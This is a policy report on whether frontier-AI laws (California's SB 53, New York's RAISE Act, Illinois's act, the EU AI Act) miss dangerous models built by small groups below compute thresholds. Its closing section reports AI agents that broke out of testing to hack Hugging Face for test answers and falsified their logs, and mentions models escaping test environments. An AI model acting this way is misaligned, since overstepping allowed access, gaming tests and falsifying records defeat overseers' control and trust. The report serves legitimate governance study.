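# Oversight of dangerous AI capability developed by small, under-resourced groups

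## How could a small group produce a dangerous AI capability?

Oversight of advanced artificial intelligence focuses on large developers, the handful of companies that can afford to train general-purpose models at or near the largest scale of their time. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes this focus in safety work and much recent regulation. Governments and the companies worry that such a model could have a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that would materially help someone cause severe harm, such as a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon. University laboratories, start-ups and independent developers also build AI systems, with a tiny fraction of the computing power, and most of the new rules don't apply to them. Whether it is safe to exempt them depends largely on whether the most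 dangerous models can come only from the largest training runs.

### The assumption behind the rules

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for regulating only the largest efforts. The paper, written by two dozen people from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, proposed safety standards for "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Regulators would need to identify these models in advance, but no reliable method existed for doing so. One option the paper suggested was a threshold based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators could exempt every model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which was perhaps more than anyone had used at the time. A clear exemption would spare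 small and academic developers, "whose models will likely contribute very little to overall risk".

They acknowledged that this depended on advanced models continuing to need large resources, which they listed as uncertain. If millions of actors could build such a model, they conceded, governments might do better to regulate use and prepare defences. They also recognised that a fixed number of FLOP produces more capability each year as algorithms improve, and that someone could take a published model from below the threshold and train it further. They deliberately excluded narrow models, such as one that optimises the virulence of pathogens, because they thought more targeted regulation would suit those better.

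Three years later, 10^26 FLOP is no longer beyond the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first model in its database to pass that threshold, in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Definitions have also changed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, "in general-purpose or specialized domains", with no fixed compute threshold. Regulators still use compute mainly because they lack a better measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that regulating by capability would be more direct, but people often learn what a system can do only after training or even deployment.

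### Who counts as a small group

A small group here means a university lab, start-up, nonprofit or set of independent developers without frontier-scale computing or a dedicated safety staff. A well-funded start-up may be able to rent several million dollars' worth of chips. A university lab usually has much less to spend, but it has specialists and is subject to the university's rules. An independent collective may consist of volunteers in several countries who have never formed a legal entity, so a regulator would have trouble finding anyone to contact. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make a similar distinction by budget in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They put small companies among the "secondary actors", who can invest in training but do not try to push the frontier, and academics, individuals and small collaborations among the "compute-limited".

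A small group may lack money, safety staff or legal coverage without lacking all three. A start-up with millions to spend on chips may employ nobody whose job is safety. A university may watch its wet laboratories closely but not the models its biologists train. A rich company with a large safety team can still train a protein model too small to meet any compute threshold. Whether a group counts as small also depends on how size is measured. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small entity with a hugely influential model, and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might look small if a law measured size by number of employees.

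### What a training run costs

For a standard language model, a simple approximation gives the training compute:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains this reasoning, and the European Commission (2025) offers developers the same formula to work out whether its rules apply to them.

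For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. This is a little under the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission's *General FAQ* uses as a rough sign of a general-purpose model. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run needs 2.1 × 10^8 chip-seconds, or about 58,000 chip-hours, and costs about $117,000. A group with 64 of these chips would finish in 38 days.

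The assumed speed is about 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100 chip, within the 30–50% range that Epoch AI gives as typical for large training runs. The assumed price is on the low side for late 2026. An index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The table uses both prices for the worked example and for training runs of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the best-known legal thresholds.

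| Training compute | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 58,000 | $117,000 | $160,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | $19 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $139 million | $190 million |

These figures are illustrative and cover only chip rental for one successful run, not staff, data or failed runs. Their orders of magnitude are still informative. A research grant or a start-up's first investment round could plausibly cover the smallest run in the table. The largest costs about 1,200 times as much, and no small group will pay for it. If a small group produces something dangerous, it will have to do so without outspending the leaders.

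### Four routes to capability

One way is to train a specialised model. A biological AI model learns from protein or genome sequences to predict or design biological molecules, and it can do this well without being able to hold a conversation. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, which took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for the language model GPT-3. At the prices assumed above, 10^20 FLOP costs $139. But DeepMind was not a small group, and the price of the final training run excludes the expertise that went into designing it. In specialised fields, a lack of good data can also limit a group more than a lack of chips.

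A group can also start from somebody else's model. An open-weight model is one whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download, run and modify. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a smaller set of data, which costs very little compared with the original training. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In March 2023, Stanford researchers combined the two methods to make a model called Alpaca, fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model for less than $600. Anderljung and colleagues list this as a case of rapid proliferation, but add that later research found Alpaca fell short of the OpenAI model. Alpaca was cheap because Meta and OpenAI had already paid for most of the development. Compute accounting can leave out this earlier work. For example, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines let a developer exclude the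 compute that trained the parent model in a distillation.

Building an agent system requires no training. Developers wrap an existing model in software, called a scaffold, that lets it use tools, work through many steps and check its own results. They can also spend more inference compute, the computation used to run a model, by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Goemans and colleagues report that one such technique let a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Their main example of a dangerous skill is Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Google is a large developer, but Goemans and colleagues cite several outside teams that have since built systems for finding vulnerabilities. They grant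 that most scaffolds do not advance the frontier, and that elaborate ones take expertise and inference compute to build and test, but they worry that a good method spreads freely once it is known. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for abuse and cut a user off, but nobody can do this when the weights are on a private machine.

The remaining possibility is a more efficient algorithm, one that reaches the same performance with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 22 months. At the central rate, a thousandfold saving takes ten halvings, or a little under seven years. A run costing about $139,000 would then match the capability of a 10^26 FLOP model. To get there early, a small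 group would have to find in one step what takes the whole field several years. That is possible, but it looks like the least likely of the four, especially since, as Pilz and colleagues observe, the largest companies hire many of the best researchers, often make such discoveries first, and increasingly keep them secret.

In practice, groups mix these methods. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, attributes the growing power of low-compute models to agent workflows and compression techniques, such as storing each parameter with fewer digits. An impressive result from any of these methods is not necessarily a dangerous capability. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, proposes that a skill becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Reciting textbook virology to a virologist does not meet this test, because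 the virologist already knows the material.

### Reaching a capability first, or reproducing it later

It matters a great deal whether a small group reaches a capability before or after the large developers. If a large developer gets there first, it may have tested for the danger and warned governments, and defenders have had some time to prepare, but there may be no warning if the small group is first.

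Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of the order in which developers usually reach a capability. Hardware prices determine how many computing operations a budget buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. When hardware prices fall or algorithms improve, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also produces more performance, which helps the leaders too (the performance effect). If a capability appears above a certain level of performance, the largest investor crosses that level first, a mid-sized company later, and eventually an individual, by which time the leader has moved well ahead. In this model, small groups reproduce capabilities that larger developers reached first. The lag can be short. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that other developers commonly matched a new result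 within one to two years.

The lead may also shrink. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared a developer with a constant $1,000 training budget to one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. They measured both by loss, the error a model makes in predicting text. Because each extra unit of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before, the gap widens at first and then closes. On their main figures, the gap peaks a little over three years after the small budget was state of the art; with an older scaling law, it peaks after about ten years. In their real-world data, models that are cheap to run have been catching up with the best, but the evidence on models that are cheap to train was inconclusive. They also doubt that the result holds once models learn from synthetic data or by trial and error (reinforcement learning) instead of from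 a fixed stock of human text. This reservation is serious because Goemans and colleagues describe this later stage of training as increasingly important and expensive since late 2024.

Large developers will probably reach broad capabilities first, but this order is least reliable where scale matters least. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous capabilities may first arise in highly specialised models that need little compute. They could also first arise in an agent system, because the company that trained the underlying model cannot try every tool and scaffold that outsiders will attach to it. The effect of a new algorithm depends on whether its discoverers publish it. If they do, large developers can apply it at once with far bigger budgets and regain their lead. If they keep it secret, the assumption in Pilz and colleagues' model that everyone shares in efficiency gains fails.

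### Accident and misuse

A dangerous capability can cause harm through deliberate misuse or by accident. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) distinguishes help with biological weapons and cyberattacks from technical failures such as security flaws and misalignment (a system pursuing aims its developers did not want). Biology makes a similar distinction between biosafety, which means preventing accidental exposure to harmful biological material or its accidental release, and biosecurity, which means preventing its theft, misuse or deliberate release.

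Careful testing and a person responsible for safety help a small group guard against accidents, but they do not restrain a group that intends harm. Anderljung and colleagues thought that intent would make the makers of dangerous narrow models easier to hold liable, since someone who optimises a model for toxicity can hardly claim to be surprised by the result. A harder case is when a group publishes the weights of a model it never tested, and a stranger discovers and uses a dangerous capability the group didn't know about. The stranger is clearly misusing the model, while the group has made an honest mistake that it cannot undo because it cannot recall the copies.

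## Which developers do frontier-AI laws cover, and why are small ones left out?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act and the European Union's AI Act set the main rules for developers of advanced AI in the United States and Europe. All four classify developers mainly by training compute, and the state laws also by revenue. A small group that published an untested model with a dangerous capability would almost certainly not break any of the three state laws. The EU might require some paperwork from it about copyright and training data, but none about the danger.

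Congress has not passed a frontier-AI law. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 threshold remains in state law.

### California's two tiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one that learns from broad data, produces general output and adapts to many tasks. A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier model", and anyone who has trained or begun training one is a "frontier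 developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a rich corporation can't avoid the "large" category by training its models in a subsidiary.

The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. If a company used 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a base model and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. The finished model would be a frontier model even though neither stage exceeded the threshold alone.

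The law is less clear when different developers carry out the two stages. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. The total exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but a person counts as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, that much compute on the model, and the start-up has used one ten-thousandth of it. On the natural reading, it has no obligations under the law. The opposite reading would make every hobbyist who adapted such a model a frontier developer, which is hard to reconcile with the legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies.

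Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report gives the developer's website and contact method, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any restrictions on use. The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. It may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

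Large frontier developers have much more to do:

- They must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, decide on safeguards, secure unreleased weights and manage risks from using models internally. They have to review it every year.
- Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played.
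- They normally send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months.
- They must give safety staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

The civil penalty, at most $1 million per violation, applies only to this upper tier. A company with little revenue that trains a frontier model using investors' money must report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. The act also does not require the company to assess the model for dangerous capabilities.

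The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes small groups, because it requires a frontier developer and, in the main part of the act, a frontier model. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. If a small group's model helped someone kill 60 people, the event would fall outside the definition. California encourages voluntary reports about models that are not frontier models, but only asks frontier developers for them.

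### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a broader bill in 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original version covered models above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from these if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which a well-funded start-up might spend. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity".

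New York's governor signed the RAISE Act amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's definitions almost word for word, including the 10^26-operation threshold, the counting of later modifications and the $500 million revenue tier. It removes the cost test and the distillation clause. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the new revenue test narrowed the class of large frontier developers, and the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones. As in California, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

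The duties of each tier are also close to California's, but every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and share the cost of running the scheme. The office can make further rules, including reporting requirements.

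New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. No New York university is likely to train a 10^26 FLOP model soon, so the exemption makes little difference now, but it would matter more if the legislature lowered the compute threshold. Independent researchers and companies founded by professors would not qualify. A collective that passed 10^26 FLOP could in principle fall under the law even without setting up a company, because the law's definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert".

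Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. The version one chamber passed, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same compute and revenue thresholds, the same basic transparency report for every frontier developer, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Large frontier developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the audit as the main step beyond California and New York. Neither the auditor nor the company may hold a financial interest in the other, and the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. The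 firm describes the three state laws, none of which covers developers below 10^26 FLOP, as a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

### The European Union's lower lines

The EU's AI Act covers far more developers. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model above that threshold that can only transcribe speech or forecast the weather is too narrow to count, and a model below it could count if it were general enough.

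The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. All of these duties apply regardless of the provider's revenue.

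The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, degree of autonomy and number of users. None of the three state laws contains such a power. The Commission could in theory designate a small group's model, but it would first need to know what the model can do, and small groups have no duty to test for dangerous capabilities. The power wouldn't normally cover a model designed only for proteins, because such a model isn't general-purpose.

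Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model can become the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a parent model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would need more than 10^25 FLOP, which would cost at least $14 million at the rental prices used earlier. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the parent poses systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise. Ordinary fine-tuning uses much less. Because the rule measures compute, it can miss a low-compute modification that removes a model's safeguards.

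The Act also excludes models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and it excludes research and testing done before a model reaches the market. A university can therefore train and study a model without becoming a provider. If it then posts the weights for anyone to use for any purpose, it will struggle to argue that the model is solely for research.

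Open-source developers get a separate, partial exemption. If a group publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a free and open licence, it doesn't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. It still needs the copyright policy and the training-data summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

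### Four developers under the four laws

The table applies these rules to four hypothetical developers, each active in all four jurisdictions. A university lab trains a model with 10^21 FLOP. A start-up uses 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune an open-weight model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A volunteer collective publishes the weights of a language model that took 10^24 FLOP to train. A company has used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP on a frontier model and had revenue of $20 million last year. The state columns show the legal position once the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

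| Developer | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University lab | No duties | No duties | No duties | No duties for general-purpose models |
| Start-up | No duties | No duties | No duties | Not the provider of a new model |
| Collective | No duties | No duties | No duties | Copyright policy and training-data summary |
| Company with little revenue | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 15 days | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | Basic transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | Full systemic-risk duties |

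The start-up has no duties under the rules for models, but criminal law, liability law and export controls still apply to it. It may also have duties under other parts of the AI Act if it sells a product for a sensitive use such as hiring.

Of the three smaller developers, only the collective has any duty here, and neither of its EU duties requires it to find out whether the model is dangerous. Even these duties may not apply, because placing a model on the market under the Act involves commercial activity, and volunteers who give a model away could argue that they aren't engaged in any. If the Commission designated the model, they would have the same systemic-risk duties as Google.

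The company has far fewer obligations in the United States than in the EU. Renting the chips for its training run would have cost more than $200 million at the earlier prices, so although its revenue is low, it isn't short of money. The states nevertheless require little more than a description of its product and notice when something has gone badly wrong. The EU requires it to assess the risks and can fine it up to €15 million if it doesn't.

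### Why legislators left small developers out

One reason for leaving out small developers is the burden of compliance. The findings in California's act call for a law that tracks the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A ten-person group could hardly meet the upper tier's requirements to maintain a published framework, send the state quarterly summaries and, in Illinois, pay for an annual audit. The argument is much weaker for the lower tier, where the basic transparency report has seven items, most of which an open-source project already puts on its download page. Finding out whether the law applies may be a greater burden for a small group than meeting these lighter duties.

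Cost also shaped the politics. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the final vote, lists changes made to address opposition. The amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The bill's critics at that point were business associations, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce. The higher revenue threshold helped mid-sized companies but not university labs or volunteers, who were never near $100 million.

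New York and the EU address research freedom more explicitly than California does, by exempting academic work. California's SB 53 instead aims to give researchers more computing power. It sets up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would sit within the University of California if possible. Most academic models pose no risk of catastrophe, and academics do much of the work of testing and understanding companies' models, so it makes sense to avoid rules that would slow them down. But New York bases its exemption on the institution and the kind of work, even though the danger depends on the model.

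A compute threshold also makes a regulator's job manageable. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, few enough for a small office to track, whereas there are thousands of university labs and start-ups, and far more people who fine-tune models at home. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider whether developers can know before training that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute and revenue meet all three criteria fairly well, while a direct test of capability meets them poorly.

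These practical reasons rest on a belief that danger appears first at scale, so that leaving small groups out adds little risk. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 FLOP threshold. Researchers disagree about whether 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP is the right threshold, and whether any such figure can separate dangerous models from safe ones.

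California's legislature kept part of Newsom's earlier warning. In another of SB 53's findings, it concedes that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed. The finding creates no duty and does not specify what would trigger new legislation. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly repeats California's sentence, but New York's findings omit it.

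The annual review, whose first report is due by January 1, 2027, is unlikely to lead to action on this finding. The department took public comments until June, but the review is meant to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier and the definition of a large frontier developer focused on well-resourced companies. As training runs grow, this points towards raising the threshold. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers. That power was also dropped in the negotiations, so only the legislature can now extend the law to smaller developers.

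### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed moving further away from regulating individual models. They argued that the law should apply to companies based on their own characteristics, much as banking law applies to banks. It could cover companies whose total annual spending on AI research and development reaches a figure such as $1 billion.

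One argument for using a company's total spending instead of training compute to decide which developers a law covers is that longer reasoning and later training have made training compute a worse measure of capability. Two models on opposite sides of a compute threshold may be equally capable. Companies also revise their models constantly, and it isn't always clear when one model ends and the next begins. Total spending changes more slowly and is harder to disguise.

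They also argued that many of the risks come from how a company behaves. Weak security can let a rival or a foreign government steal its model weights or research secrets. Staff may use a powerful model internally for months before any public release, or managers may ignore a warning from their own safety team. A regulator who examines one model at release will miss much of this. Rules about uses have a different fault because they burden the many businesses that apply AI rather than the few that build it.

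Ball and Ramakrishnan make a good argument about large companies, and SB 53 partly follows it. The law's upper tier depends on revenue, and its framework covers internal use and security. But revenue is a poor substitute for the spending they had in mind. A laboratory that spends $2 billion of its investors' money and sells nothing would meet their test, yet California would put it in the lower tier.

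Like a high compute threshold, the proposal exempts small groups, as Ball and Ramakrishnan intended. A $1 billion trigger might also release the company in the table from its remaining duties, because a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP can cost well under $500 million. The proposal is a sensible way to spare smaller firms if the danger comes from large companies, but it doesn't help find a dangerous model built by anyone else.

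### California's proposal to cover all developers

In November 2026 California's government proposed going beyond SB 53. Governor Newsom had ordered a review in September. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts by individuals to create biological weapons with AI products, as well as AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures. The California Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the sociologist Alondra Nelson.

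The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), sets out the main recommendations. The state would write baseline safety standards instead of leaving each large company to write its own framework, as it does now. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, report more kinds of incident, and prepare verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

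A headline in the announcement refers to baseline standards for "all AI developers", but the recommendation itself refers to standards that "all AI companies must follow". A university, an unpaid collective or a student who fine-tunes a model at home is a developer but not a company in the ordinary sense. The announcement doesn't define either term or give a compute or revenue threshold for the new standards, so it is unclear whether they would cover universities or individuals. The announcement also mentions independent oversight of "powerful AI models", which suggests that at least some of the duties would depend on what a model can do.

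Read literally, the proposal would be unworkable for the smallest developers, because a graduate student who trains a dozen models in a term can't bring in an independent tester at every stage of each one. A statute would presumably need to either exempt developers below some threshold or give small groups very light duties. The proposal's shutdown power also wouldn't work on copies of a model whose weights are already public.

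Newsom's recommendations are not yet law. He leaves office in January 2027, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. The legislature would have to decide who counts as a developer. When it last considered that question, it started with a broader bill, but negotiations narrowed the bill to exclude every model below the compute threshold.

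## Can a dangerous model fall below a compute threshold?

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the large developer Anthropic, wrote on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which puts them below the compute threshold in the three state laws. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some took considerably less compute than the threshold. He also wrote that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses to train Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, also gives his explanation that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and not only from more compute.

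The figure apparently covers all of training, including reinforcement learning and other later stages. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish confirmed this. Another commenter points out that "most" would still allow Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10^26 FLOP. If one of them does, Anthropic is a large frontier developer under California's SB 53 and must publish a safety framework. But the transparency reports and incident reports apply only to individual frontier models, so a Claude model below the threshold would be exempt from both, even though the law covers the company.

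### How capability and counted compute separate

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines techniques that preserve or raise a model's capability while using less training compute: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using more inference compute. Developers mostly adopt these techniques to save money or get better results, so a model can fall below a threshold without anyone intending to avoid the law.

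Better algorithms have the same effect. Researchers sometimes describe it with a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = counted FLOP × efficiency multiplier

The multiplier is 1 in a chosen reference year and rises as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, the multiplier reaches 10 after about 27 months, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would then perform like a 10^26 FLOP model from the reference year. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a much faster rate, at which the multiplier would reach 10 in less than seven months. A commenter objects that the post's results span a very wide interval and depend heavily on choices that shouldn't matter much, so I would put little weight on the exact figure.

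All four laws count the operations a developer performs, regardless of how efficiently it uses them. A legislature would have to keep lowering its threshold as algorithms improved if it wanted to represent a fixed level of capability, or keep raising it if it wanted to follow the largest training runs. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53 as a better first step than the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, but says the law's value will depend partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of the frontier.

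In distillation, much of the relevant computation happens before the new model exists. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a "teacher" with 200 billion parameters. Another developer collects 100 billion tokens of the teacher's answers and trains a "student" with 8 billion parameters on them. By the formula given earlier, training the student takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^11 = 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, about one forty-thousandth of the teacher's training compute. Generating the answers adds about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, since it requires only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter per token.

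SB 53's definition, as AGORA reproduces it, counts the original training run and later modifications but doesn't mention a teacher model's compute. The EU's AI Act counts the generation of synthetic training data, which could include the 4 × 10^22 FLOP used to generate the teacher's answers, but the European Commission's guidelines exclude the teacher's own training. The student's total is under 10^23 FLOP even if generating the answers is counted. The student won't necessarily be as capable as its teacher, as the Alpaca example showed.

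California's law, on its natural reading, doesn't hold a developer who fine-tunes published weights responsible for the compute that trained them. The same is true of a developer who expands the model by adding parameters and continuing to train it. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have closed part of this gap. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill could have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million.

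For fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a cutoff of 15% of the original training compute, compared with one third in the Commission's guidelines. For a parent model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 15% is 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $6 million of chip rental at $2 an hour. This cutoff would be stricter for companies that do extensive further training. But it would make no difference to the start-up in the earlier comparison of the four laws, which fine-tuned such a model with 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.03% of the original compute. A cutoff low enough to cover the start-up would also cover a vast number of harmless adaptations.

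Compute thresholds generally exclude inference, although California counts reinforcement learning, which requires a model to produce many trial answers during training. Once training ends, a user can use as much compute as they like on longer reasoning or repeated attempts without changing the model's legal status. If a model solves a task in 2% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The gain is usually smaller in practice because real attempts tend to share the same mistakes, and it only helps if the user can recognise a correct answer. It still matters for small groups, which couldn't afford to run a model this way for millions of customers but may need only one success to achieve a single harmful goal.

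The table summarises how California and the EU treat each kind of computation.

| Source of capability | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | No adjustment for efficiency | No adjustment, but the Commission can designate a model below the threshold |
| Distillation | Counts the student's training; silent on the teacher | Counts the student's training and can count generated data; excludes the teacher's training |
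| Fine-tuning by the original developer | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning by someone else | On the natural reading, only their own compute can make them a frontier developer | Can create a new provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute |
| Inference compute after release | Not counted | Not counted |

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack and that agents falsified parts of their activity logs. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed their own incidents, and the Governor of California now refers to dozens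 of cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms.

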